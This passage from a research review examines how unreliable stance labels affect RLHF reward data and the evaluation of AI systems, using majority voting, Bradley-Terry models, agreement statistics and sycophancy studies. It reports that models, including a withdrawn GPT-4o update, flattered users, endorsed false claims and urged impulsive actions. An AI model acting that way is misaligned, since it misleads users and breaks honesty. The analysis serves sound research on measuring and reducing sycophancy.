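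Stance guidelines could easily do the same. If a reply counted as an endorsement only when it contained "yes" or "I agree", annotators would hardly ever disagree. But they would miss Carla's "Exactly" and count "Yes, if you want to kill the high street" as an endorsement. For truly subjective labels, Kraus and Kroll would rather rely on people's ordinary understanding of a concept than define it exhaustively.

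One defence of strict rules is that the fault lies with that particular rule. Röttger and colleagues point out that other people can examine and dispute written criteria, whereas nobody can inspect the private criteria of twenty crowd workers. Doing without rules doesn't guarantee valid labels either, since at a kappa of 0.20 the label on a disputed tweet depends heavily on who read it.

This answers the objection only if somebody checks the rules against something other than agreement. For *StutterStigma-TR*, an outside evaluator reviewed 750 posts from the standpoint of lived experience and matched the annotators' consensus label on 83.7% of them. This check is useful but partial, because the evaluator had to use the same three classes and so couldn't show that the classes were badly chosen.

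For stance, a research team could have a second group of readers label a few hundred replies without the detailed rules. If most of these readers agree with one another but not with the official label, the rule has probably changed the meaning of "support". If they are divided, the rule settles an open question, as intended, and the team only needs to tell users how.

### A worked guideline

One test case is Dev's ambiguous reply to Ana's news about Mill Street, "They did the same to the high street where I grew up". A prescriptive guideline for the thread could read as follows.

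The target is the proposal to close Mill Street to cars. The label should not reflect the reply's stance toward Ana or the council, or whether the news is true.

Permitted evidence: Ana's message, the reply, and facts that most adults know. Do not look at the writer's profile or other posts.

1. If the reply has nothing to do with the closure, even by comparison, choose "neutral" and give "unrelated" as the reason.
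2. If it gives points on both sides and no overall verdict, choose "neutral" and give "mixed".
3. If it openly favours or opposes the closure, choose "support" or "oppose".
4. Otherwise, imagine the writer adding a sentence in favour of the closure, and then one against it. If only one would fit naturally with what the writer has said, choose that side. If both would fit, choose "neutral" and give "no clear side".
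5. Rate your confidence from 1 to 5. If it is 3 or lower, add a second choice.

Dev's reply passes the first step because "the same" refers to closing a street. The second and third steps don't apply because the reply contains no points for or against and no open verdict. Dev could naturally continue with either "and it's lovely now" or "and half the shops shut", so the fourth step gives the label "neutral", with "no clear side" as the reason. An annotator who still reads the reply as a complaint can give a low confidence rating and choose "oppose" as the second label.

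The fourth step allows limited inference. If Dev had written "That's how they ruined the high street where I grew up", he still wouldn't have stated his view of Mill Street. But it would be strange for him to add a sentence in favour of the new closure, so the label would be "oppose".

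## What happens when uncertain stance judgements enter reward data?

Random mistakes about stance make reward data less informative, but a developer can compensate by collecting more labels. If annotators tend to make the same mistake, or share a preference for answers that agree with the user, more labels don't help and training can make the problem worse. A developer can't distinguish these cases using agreement rates, because annotators who share a mistake also agree with one another.

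### Combining several labels

The simplest way to turn several labels into one is a majority vote. Suppose five annotators choose between two labels, each is right 80% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

where the terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five are right. ToxiChat's combined labels were much better than its individual ones for the same reason.

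Majority voting fails on replies that most annotators misread in the same way. If each annotator has a 20% chance of recognizing the shop owner's "Brilliant" as sarcasm, a majority of five gets it right only 6% of the time. Suppose one reply in seven is like this, and annotators are right about the rest 90% of the time. Their average accuracy is still 80%, but a majority of five is right only 86% of the time, and adding annotators doesn't improve that.

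A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each option, not just the majority choice. If three annotators choose "support" and two choose "comment", the soft label is 60% "support" and 40% "comment", so a model can learn that the reply is unclear. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) applies this to reward models, using the share of annotators who preferred each answer. But if all the annotators misread a reply, its soft label is as wrong as the majority vote.

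The Dawid-Skene model, from 1979, takes annotators' habits into account. It assumes that each reply has one true label and that each annotator has a fixed probability of choosing each label, given the true one. The probability that the true label is c is then

P(c | labels) ∝ μ(c) × Πᵣ πᵣ(yᵣ | c)

Here μ(c) is how common label c is, yᵣ is the label annotator r chose, and πᵣ(yᵣ | c) is the rate at which that annotator chooses yᵣ when the true label is c. Nobody knows the true labels or the annotators' rates, so the method guesses the labels, estimates the rates from them, re-estimates the labels from the rates, and repeats until the estimates settle.

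For example, suppose 30% of replies are endorsements, and three annotators each recognize half of them and wrongly mark 2% of the other replies. If only one of the three marks a reply as an endorsement, the majority label is "not an endorsement". The model instead gives a 74% chance that it is one, because these annotators often miss endorsements but rarely mark other replies as endorsements.

Xu and Jurgens (2026) point out in *Beyond Consensus* that models of this kind treat disagreement as a sign of unreliable annotators rather than ambiguous items. The basic version also assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent once the true label is fixed. If most annotators miss a certain kind of sarcasm, the model will tend to rate the one who recognizes it as less reliable. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) use a variant that keeps the probability of each label instead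 of choosing the most likely one, and report that rankings of AI systems then depend less on which annotators took part. Their proof of this stability assumes that the model describes the annotators correctly, so it doesn't cover misreadings that annotators share.

The method also needs enough overlapping labels to estimate each annotator's habits, and preference datasets often lack them. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of rated chatbot answers, had about 1,000 annotators, who rarely labelled the same items.

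### The stance judgement inside a preference

Much reward data comes from annotators who see two AI answers to the same message and choose the better one, without being asked about stance. Suppose Ben asks a chatbot, "The council can't close a street without a referendum, so how do I demand one?", and no such rule exists. In one answer, the AI writes him a polished letter demanding the referendum. In the other, it tells him that the council doesn't need one and explains how to object to the closure.

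An annotator might prefer the letter because they believe in the rule, did not notice the claim, think it rude to correct people, or simply like the letter, but the dataset records only the preference.

The Bradley-Terry model is a standard way to learn from such choices. It gives each answer a score, or reward, r, and assumes that only the difference between the scores matters:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

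With equal scores, A has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises that to 73%, and a lead of 2.2 raises it to 90%. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes the training step, which minimizes −log P for the answers that annotators chose. The formula is the same whether an answer won because it was accurate or because it agreed with the user.

### What 73% agreement implies

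Early papers on this kind of training report how often annotators agreed: 72% of the time in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where people chose between two summaries, and 72.6% for the main annotators in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

Suppose every pair has a better answer, and each annotator independently picks the worse one with probability e. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

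agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If annotators agree 73% of the time, their error rate e is about 0.16. The equation also has a second solution, e ≈ 0.84, which would mean annotators are usually wrong, and agreement alone can't rule it out.

Now suppose that error-free annotators would prefer A to B 90% of the time. With an error rate of 16%, the share who actually choose A is

0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16 ≈ 0.77

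A's lead in reward shrinks from 2.2 to 1.2. A reward model with enough data still learns the right order, but establishing it takes at least twice as many comparisons. The 16% is an upper estimate if some of the disagreement reflects real differences in taste, as the 90% in this example implies.

The 2020 paper allows a rough check on whether errors are independent. Single annotators agreed with the researchers 72% of the time. If annotators and researchers all made independent errors at the rate this implies, the majority vote of three annotators should agree with the researchers about 78% of the time. The actual figure was 77%, so errors on the summaries seem to have been mostly independent, apart from any that annotators and researchers shared, which this check can't detect.

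The same paper tested whether filtering labels improves reward models. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but leaving them out made the reward model less accurate. Leaving out labels from the annotators who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. This would be expected if the bad labels were mostly random, since a noisy label still contains some information.

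### Agreement in recent preference data

Agreement has not clearly improved since then. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three or more experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Raw agreement was 71.4% and Fleiss's kappa was 0.428. The choices were hard because the researchers kept only the two best reports for each question.

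In *TaP* (2025), people labelling 300 samples agreed with one another close to 80% of the time. AI models labelling the same samples agreed more than 90% of the time, but this may only mean that they have similar tendencies.

Higher agreement figures often come after filtering, which also raised agreement on the SemEval tweets. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected three to five ratings per pair of responses, from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.489. It rose to 0.878 after they kept only the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropped pairs where even these were far apart or averaged near zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report 0.890 for more than 40,000 pairs after similar filtering.

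*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) reports weighted kappas of 0.268 and 0.389 for the unfiltered ratings of two datasets. Annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second, not counting pairs on which every annotator had only a slight preference or none.

Ties cause much of the disagreement, as the neutral class does in stance data. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers with an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one person chose a tie and the other preferred one answer. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues gave annotators no option for equally good answers, to make them look more closely. Annotators can still find two answers equally good, but their labels no longer show it. They may pick at random, which adds noise, or always pick the friendlier answer, which adds bias.

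People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. A switch to "about the same" presumably counted as a change, so these rates aren't comparable with the 73% above. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that inconsistency in people's ratings of harm varied gradually from person to person, with no separate group of bad annotators to remove.

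### Why annotators prefer different answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined samples of the divided pairs and recorded possible reasons for each split. Length was the most common, recorded for 38% of the pairs in one dataset and 44% in the other. Formatting, unclear requests and taste in creative writing were also common. Factual or other errors were recorded for 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes.

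That conclusion seems too strong. Almost any two answers differ in length, so a researcher can usually find a reasonable explanation for a split after the fact, even if one annotator was careless. The retest results also suggest that a fair amount of disagreement comes from annotators who would choose differently on another day.

Their list has no category for whether an answer endorses the user's claim, but such cases appear under other categories. In one example, a user asks why Latinos are privileged. One answer says that Latinos, like all people, can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other rejects the assumption. The researchers classify this as a disagreement between two kinds of refusal, but the answers also take different stances toward the user's premise.

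Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found that Bradley-Terry reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on divided pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even after training on every individual label. Reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer were better at identifying divided pairs. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random divided pair above a random undivided one, was 0.16 higher than that of standard models. This helps when people disagree openly, but it can't reveal a preference for agreement that most annotators share.

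### Errors that favour the user

Suppose that 60% of annotators would choose Ben's letter over the correction. With unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry model scores the letter about 0.4 higher than the correction. Collecting more labels would only make the estimate of that difference more precise.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate how such a lead changes a model's answers. Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm a user's view even when it is wrong, and RLHF is training on rewards learned from human feedback. In their idealized model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favors high rewards, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a chatbot endorsed Ben's claim 20% of the time before training, and every endorsing answer earns 0.4 more reward than every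 correction. After training, it would endorse the claim 27% of the time at β = 1 and 65% at β = 5.

In this model, the reward gap between agreement and correction comes only from pairs in which one answer endorses the user's claim and the other corrects it. Clear preferences for correcting serious errors can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. For example, if the endorsing answer wins nine such pairs by 55% to 45% but loses a tenth pair by 95% to 5%, the average reward favours correction.

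Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On these questions, generating more new answers and keeping only the one with the highest reward increased the share of kept answers that endorsed the mistake. On the other questions, it reduced that share.

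This is direct evidence that optimizing against existing reward models can increase agreement with false claims, but it doesn't show that annotators' stance judgements are the cause. A reward model that can't identify the right answer to a trivia question might score a wrong one higher even if no user had suggested it.

### Do annotators prefer agreeable answers?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for the bias in the preference data itself. An AI grader, which they had checked against human labels, rated how far each answer in three datasets agreed with the user. HH-RLHF contains crowd workers' choices of the more helpful answer, Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of a public website, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. The gap in the table is how often the preferred answer was the more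 agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all pairs | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

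In the remaining pairs, both answers were equally agreeable. When they differed in agreeableness, people preferred the more agreeable one 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. This preference is weak, and much of it is harmless because agreeing with a valid claim is usually correct. The 23.4% figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is worrying, but it may be imprecise because a category needed only just over 100 pairs to appear in the results.

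The comparison also doesn't hold other qualities constant, so agreeable answers may have won for other reasons. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier study by Sharma and colleagues that controlled for truthfulness and other qualities, and found that people were still more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. But random errors by the AI grader would make the gaps look smaller than they are, much as annotator errors turn 90% into 77%.

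Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how a hidden preference for agreement affects training when AI judges supply the reward, though they did not train reward models on these datasets. They asked an AI model to write grading instructions for values such as "supportiveness". The prompt didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that validate the user's views. After 1,000 training steps, a small language model wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of test cases when the judge emphasized such values, and in 36.9% when it favoured their opposites. The gap had grown from 0.3 percentage points at step 10. But the researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to have this effect, and with 20 random values the differences went in both directions.

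### Endorsement that annotators miss

Some annotators may fail to notice endorsement rather than prefer it. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied AI answers to Reddit posts by people in distress, and separated comforting the writer ("Soothe") from agreeing with the writer's account of who or what was to blame ("Endorse"). For example, an answer can comfort somebody whose friend cancelled dinner without agreeing that the friend is selfish.

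When two clinically trained raters both found endorsement, a majority of lay raters found it only 60% of the time. When both experts found none, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. If 30% of answers contained endorsement, about a third of the answers the lay majority flagged would not contain it. The AI endorsed more when told to act as a friend and less when told to act as a therapist, but lay raters found the two about equally helpful.

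The lay figures come from majority votes, so the missed cases are more than one person's slips. The experts also had trouble with endorsement. Their kappa was 0.40 for "Endorse" and 0.80 for "Soothe". Rarity probably doesn't explain the difference, since the three behaviours in "Endorse" each appeared in 19–40% of answers, a more even split than the 80–93% for those in "Soothe". Although the study didn't train a reward model, it is the closest link between stance labelling and reward data, because it shows people overlooking endorsement in the kind of answer they also rate for helpfulness.

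### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case outside research is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

One of several changes to GPT‑4o was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

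OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. None of them tested specifically for sycophancy, and the automatic tests gave good results. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive user results. Like the new reward signal, those results measured whether users liked the answers, so they were likely to share its bias.

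This is limited evidence about reward data, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and changed several things at once without publishing a test of the ratings alone. A thumbs-up also differs from a paid annotator's comparison, since the person giving it wrote the message and usually has a stake in the answer. Shapira and colleagues suspect that bias toward agreement is strongest when the same person writes the message and rates the answers, because someone whose message contains a mistake will also tend to reward answers that share it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures neither confirm this nor rule it out, because the three datasets differ in many other ways.

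### Separate labels or one preference?

One remedy is to ask annotators about stance separately. For Ben's question, they would record whether his claim is true, whether each answer endorses it, corrects it or does neither, and which answer they prefer overall. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly recommends measuring agreement, correctness and calibration (whether confidence matches accuracy) separately when testing for sycophancy.

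With separate labels, a developer can decide how much agreement should count. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward:

corrected reward = r − λA

Here A is 1 if the answer endorses the user's claim and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty, which applies only when the claim is false. In their model, the right λ stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained chatbot as little as possible. They haven't tested this correction, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy.

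The penalty's accuracy depends on the labels used to set it. Shapira and colleagues warn that implicit stance makes neutrality hard to tell from soft endorsement, and that training may exploit a detector's errors. If a detector missed the same 40% of endorsements that the lay raters missed, a chatbot could learn to endorse false claims in ways the detector doesn't catch, such as drafting Ben's letter without writing "you're right".

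One overall preference is cheaper to collect than separate ratings, and it may work just as well for general quality. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 92.4 for one trained on five separate ratings. This result doesn't count against a separate stance label, because none of the five ratings was about stance and RewardBench doesn't specifically test whether a reward model favours agreement with mistaken users.

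Narrower questions can also raise agreement. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), three annotators judged whether each answer was correct. All three agreed on 61% of the answers at first, and on 75% after the researchers told them to focus on major errors and omissions. With two options, this means pairwise agreement rose from 74% to 83%. Agreement on stance questions may not improve as easily, given that the expert kappa for "Endorse" was 0.40.

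Estimates of how often annotators misjudge stance when they compare AI answers are still mostly guesses based on the rumour and debate datasets. Error rates from tweets could be too high for chatbot answers, which are longer and rarely sarcastic. They could also be too low, because an answer can accept a false premise without mentioning it, as Ben's letter does. Nobody seems to have added a known amount of stance error to preference data and measured the effect on a reward model.

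Given that uncertainty, it is probably best to keep the overall preference and add stance labels where they matter most. In the data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, the two answers were equally agreeable in 40–70% of pairs, and those pairs provide little evidence of whether annotators reward agreement. A developer could use a rough automatic filter to find pairs in which only one answer seems to endorse a doubtful claim, and pay trained annotators to label those. The filter would miss some subtle endorsements, so the annotators should also label a random sample of the remaining pairs.

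## What do unreliable stance labels mean for checking AI systems?

People who label AI outputs agree about as well as people who label tweets and forum replies. They agree on roughly nine responses in ten when judging refusals, but on fewer when judging whether an answer endorses something. Labels of that quality are good enough to tell apart two AI models that behave very differently, but they are much worse for measuring rare endorsement, because false alarms can easily outnumber real cases. Using an AI judge (a model that labels other models' outputs) doesn't avoid the problem, since evaluators check the judge against the same kind of human labels.

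### Refusals and partial answers

Refusal is the easiest of these judgements, as it was in WildGuardTest. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether they could rely on the WildGuard classifier to count refusals. Three of them labelled AI responses to the 450 prompts in XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look unsafe, such as asking how to annihilate bed bugs. Pairs of annotators agreed on 89.7% to 95.3% of the responses (kappa 0.79 to 0.91), and all three agreed on 401.

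The disputed responses were mostly partial answers. In the bed bug case, the AI said it couldn't give specific pest control advice but offered general information. Another prompt asked why black olives are so much weaker than men, and the AI objected that food has no strength to compare. The labels "refusal" and "compliance" don't cover an answer that corrects the question, although correcting it is often the best response to a false belief.

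WildGuard matched the human label on 96.3% of the responses that all three annotators agreed on. Joad and colleagues conclude that the classifier is at least as consistent with the annotators as they are with one another. But the 96.3% makes the classifier look better than it is, because it excludes the disputed responses, which the annotators' own figures include. Over all the responses, WildGuard agreed with individual annotators 91.0% of the time on average, and the annotators agreed with one another 91.6% of the time, so the conclusion roughly holds.

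WildGuard did worse than the average annotator on the disputed responses. It matched the majority label on 89.5% of all responses, which implies that it matched on only about 17 of the 49 disputed ones. The average annotator is by definition in the majority on two thirds of those. WildGuard agreed most with the annotator who differed most from the other two, presumably because both counted partial answers as refusals. Joad and colleagues call these cases ambiguous rather than systematic errors, but a classifier that resolves ambiguous cases the same way every time does make a systematic error by the majority's standard. If WildGuard labeled all 32 mismatched responses as refusals when the majority did not, the measured refusal rate on these prompts would rise by about seven percentage points.

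Adding a class for partial answers does not remove all disagreement between labellers. *Code Red!* tested AI models on harmful programming requests and labelled each response as an outright refusal, a refusal with harmless information, an answer with a warning, or an answer without one. Three of its authors labelled 1,000 responses and agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.91 to 0.95. They still disagreed about how much help turns a refusal into a harmless answer, and they sometimes missed short warnings in long responses.

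The high kappa is a poor measure of those disputes because the weighting penalizes them lightly. On a four-step scale, confusing the two kinds of refusal counts a third as much as confusing a refusal with a full answer, or a ninth as much with quadratic weights. For anyone counting outright refusals, the same mistake matters as much as any other.

Refusals may also lower agreement on other labels. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, 17 annotators rated the harmfulness of 2,904 responses from four models, with an alpha of about 0.80. Alpha was notably lower for Claude Sonnet 3.5, the model that refused most. The paper suggests refusals as the cause but doesn't show that annotators disagreed about them. The prevalence effect could explain the result just as well, since only about 11% of that model's responses counted as harmful. Alpha can therefore be lowest for a very safe model even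 if annotators make no more mistakes on its responses.

### Accepted premises and sycophancy

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measures five ways an AI can protect a user's self-image, two of which are close to endorsement. "Moral endorsement" means telling users they did nothing wrong when other people think they did. "Accepting framing" means working within a user's assumptions when those assumptions are the problem. In one example, a user who has had bad falls and nearly been hit by a car while longboarding asks how to become more fearless. The AI offers strategies, while a human adviser says the fear is healthy.

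GPT-4o, an older model, judged the answers. By its labels, AI models accepted the user's framing 90% of the time and human advisers did so 60% of the time. To check these labels, three annotators familiar with the project labelled 150 answers for each behaviour, after a pilot round in which they discussed their disagreements. Agreement among the annotators, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.74 for accepting framing and 0.64 for moral endorsement. GPT-4o matched their majority label on 85% and 83% of the answers, respectively.

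Half of the answers in each sample were ones that GPT-4o had labelled as showing the behaviour. Such a sample is efficient, but its figures don't carry over directly to ordinary data. Suppose GPT-4o is right about 85% of the answers it puts in each class. If it labels 90% of AI answers as accepting the framing, the true share is

0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78

and the human figure falls from 60% to 57%. The gap between AI and people is then 21 points instead of 30. It is still large, so the main finding survives, but kappa between GPT-4o and the majority would be about 0.46 on ordinary AI answers instead of the reported 0.70. GPT-4o's instructions also told it that challenges to a premise are uncommon and that it should be conservative, which may have made it miss some.

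*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models give in when a simulated user presses for a preferred answer over five messages. A judge then scores the whole conversation from 1 to 4 for sycophancy, and separately for how well the AI acknowledged the user's feelings. In the paper's example, the user's peers have humiliated them for believing that the earth is flat. An AI that comforts the user and states firmly that the earth is round passes on both scores. Cheng and colleagues would count the comfort as one of their five sycophantic behaviours. The same reply would therefore be labelled differently under the two papers' definitions, even if no annotator made a mistake.

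Three people scored 50 of these conversations. Any two annotators gave the same sycophancy score only slightly more than half the time, but they were within one point of each other 92% of the time, and weighted kappa was 0.60. A one-point difference can still change whether the AI failed, because any score of 2 or more counts as a failure. About two thirds of the failures under ordinary instructions had a score of exactly 2, so the fail rate depends heavily on the distinction between a 1 and a 2.

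Under ordinary instructions, fail rates ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Telling Gemini to put accuracy first cut its rate to 7%. Noisy labels are unlikely to explain differences that large, though they could plausibly explain a gap of a few points between two models.

### Delusions and values in real conversations

Real chat logs are harder to label than test conversations. Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots (*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, 2026). They defined 28 codes, including one for a chatbot that endorses a delusion, and had Gemini 3 Flash apply them. For each code, they also labelled ten messages that the model had flagged and ten random ones, with three raters per message. Agreement between the raters was 0.61 (Fleiss's kappa), and the model matched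 their majority 77.9% of the time (kappa 0.57).

These figures pool all 28 codes, and 20 messages per code are too few to estimate agreement on any one code precisely. If the model matched the raters on 16 of the 20 messages for endorsed delusions, the 95% confidence interval would run from 58% to 92%. The raters and the model also saw only the three messages before the one they were judging. A chatbot that says it has awakened may be endorsing a delusion or playing a part in a story, and the user and chatbot may have agreed to tell that story much earlier in the conversation.

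Two of the researchers checked every message that the model had flagged as expressing a user's suicidal or violent thoughts, because these topics are sensitive. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages and 82 of 133 violent ones. This check removes false alarms but can't find messages the model missed, and the model had a stricter threshold for these codes, so the confirmed counts are best read as minimums.

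Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used much lighter checks. A Claude model labelled how Claude responded to users' values in about 308,000 conversations, on a scale from strong support to strong resistance, with a separate label for reframing. Six reviewers checked 80 conversations and found that the model's label matched human judgement in 90.0% of them (±6.7 points). The study did not measure agreement between reviewers. The reviewers apparently saw the model's label and judged whether it was acceptable, which makes agreement more likely than if they had chosen their own labels without seeing it.

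They also found a systematic error. When users asked for persuasive writing, such as a social media post, the model too often labelled Claude as strongly supporting the users' values. For example, if Ben asked for a post against closing Mill Street, Claude would have to argue his side well to do the job. This matters because the study reports that strong support was especially common in tasks such as writing personal content.

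| Judgement | Sample | Agreement between people | AI judge compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (Joad and colleagues) | 450 | Kappa 0.79–0.91 | 89.5% match |
| Refusal, warning or full answer (*Code Red!*) | 1,000 | Weighted kappa 0.91–0.95 | Kappa about 0.82 |
| Accepting framing (Cheng and colleagues) | 150 | Kappa 0.74 | Kappa 0.70 |
| Moral endorsement (Cheng and colleagues) | 150 | Kappa 0.64 | Kappa 0.67 |
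| Sycophancy in a conversation (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 50 | Weighted kappa 0.60 | Weighted kappa 0.75 |
| 28 codes, including endorsed delusions (Moore and colleagues) | 560 | Kappa 0.61 | Kappa 0.57 |
| Support for a user's values (Huang and colleagues) | 80 | Not measured | 90% match |

### Why rare endorsement is hard to measure

Suppose a chatbot sends 1,000 replies to users with false beliefs, and 20 of the replies endorse the user's belief. An annotator catches 90% of the endorsements and wrongly flags 5% of the other replies.

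| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsements | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other replies | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The annotator is right about 95% of the replies, yet only 18 of the 67 flagged replies (27%) are endorsements. A perfect monitor would flag exactly the 20 real ones. If an evaluator scored it against these labels, it would appear to find only 18 of 67 endorsements, so its recall (the share of cases it finds) would appear to be 27%. Its accuracy would appear to be 94.9%, compared with 93.3% for a monitor that never flags anything. A developer who looked only at accuracy might decide that the perfect monitor wasn't worth running.

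The labeling errors also make improvement look smaller than it is. If a new version of the chatbot endorses false beliefs half as often, the number of flagged replies falls only from 67 to about 59, because almost all the false alarms remain.

An evaluator who knows the annotator's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (c − f)

Here c is the share of endorsements the annotator catches and f is the share of other replies the annotator wrongly flags. In the example this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is the true share of endorsements. But the estimate is very sensitive to f. An evaluator who believed f was 4% would estimate that 3.1% of replies were endorsements, and one who believed it was 6% would estimate 0.8%. Estimating f to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 replies known not to be endorsements.

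Real studies have this problem. Huang and colleagues report strong resistance to a user's values in 3.0% of conversations. A random sample of 80 would contain two or three such cases, and the judge's overall error rate of about 10% is more than three times the size of the class. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how Claude may undermine users' judgement, compared two Claude models' ratings with one person's ratings of 50 conversations on seven features. By the stricter of its two accuracy measures, the models matched about 75% of the person's ratings. For harm that had actually occurred, the researchers adjusted the classifiers' instructions until the output fitted a handful of known cases. They found no examples of one type, distorted value judgements, so nobody knows how often its classifier would miss one.

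Evaluators usually respond by labelling a larger share of the replies that a monitor has flagged than of those it hasn't. This gives a good estimate of how many flags are right, but the estimate of recall then depends on a few labels. Say a monitor flags 30 of 1,000 replies and experts confirm 18 of them. The experts also label 97 of the other 970, so each of those stands for ten replies. The monitor's estimated recall is 100% if they find no endorsements among the 97, but 64% if they find one. If they wrongly label 5% of the 97 as endorsements, the monitor will appear to have missed about 50.

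### What human agreement does and doesn't cap

An AI judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose there are two possible labels and each person picks the right one 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two people then agree 82% of the time, while a perfect judge would match any one person 90% of the time and the majority of three people 97% of the time.

For the same reason, a judge can exceed the human agreement rate without being better than a human. A fourth person who is also right 90% of the time would match the majority of the first three 88% of the time. A judge that matched it 85% of the time would exceed the human agreement rate of 82% but still be worse than that fourth person. A fair comparison measures the judge and a person against the same majority, with the person's own label excluded from it.

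Moore and colleagues call their model's kappa of 0.57 comparable to the 0.61 between raters, but the model had the easier task of matching the raters' majority label. If the classes were about equally common and mistakes were independent, a kappa of 0.61 between raters means that each was wrong about 11% of the time. Another rater that accurate would have reached a kappa of about 0.73 against the majority. Under the same assumptions, the model's 0.57 means that it was wrong about 20% of the time.

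The judge in *FIGS* matched the median of three annotators with a weighted kappa of 0.75, which is better than each annotator matched the others (0.57 to 0.71). On a separate test set, labelled by only one person, the judge's kappa fell to 0.63. If weighted kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, a judge that scores 0.75 against the median of three people should score about 0.64 against one. That would explain the drop without the researchers having tuned the judge to the first set. But the test set had fewer than 50 conversations, so a modest real decline could still have gone unnoticed.

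The accuracy of the labels used to score a judge limits the score it can get. When the classes are balanced, label errors lower the score only modestly, as in the 90% above. With 20 endorsements in 1,000 replies, they reduce measured recall from 100% to 27%.

### Errors that people and judges share

These calculations assume that people and judges make mistakes independently. Shared mistakes raise agreement without improving accuracy. For example, Ben's letter endorses his claim only by implication. If the annotators count only open agreement as endorsement, and the judge is instructed to do the same, they will agree with each other and both miss the endorsement. A judge trained to imitate the lay raters in *What Users Cannot See* could match them closely and overlook the same endorsements. In the example with 1,000 replies, a monitor that copied the annotator's 67 flags would get a perfect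 score, higher than that of a monitor that flagged exactly the right replies.

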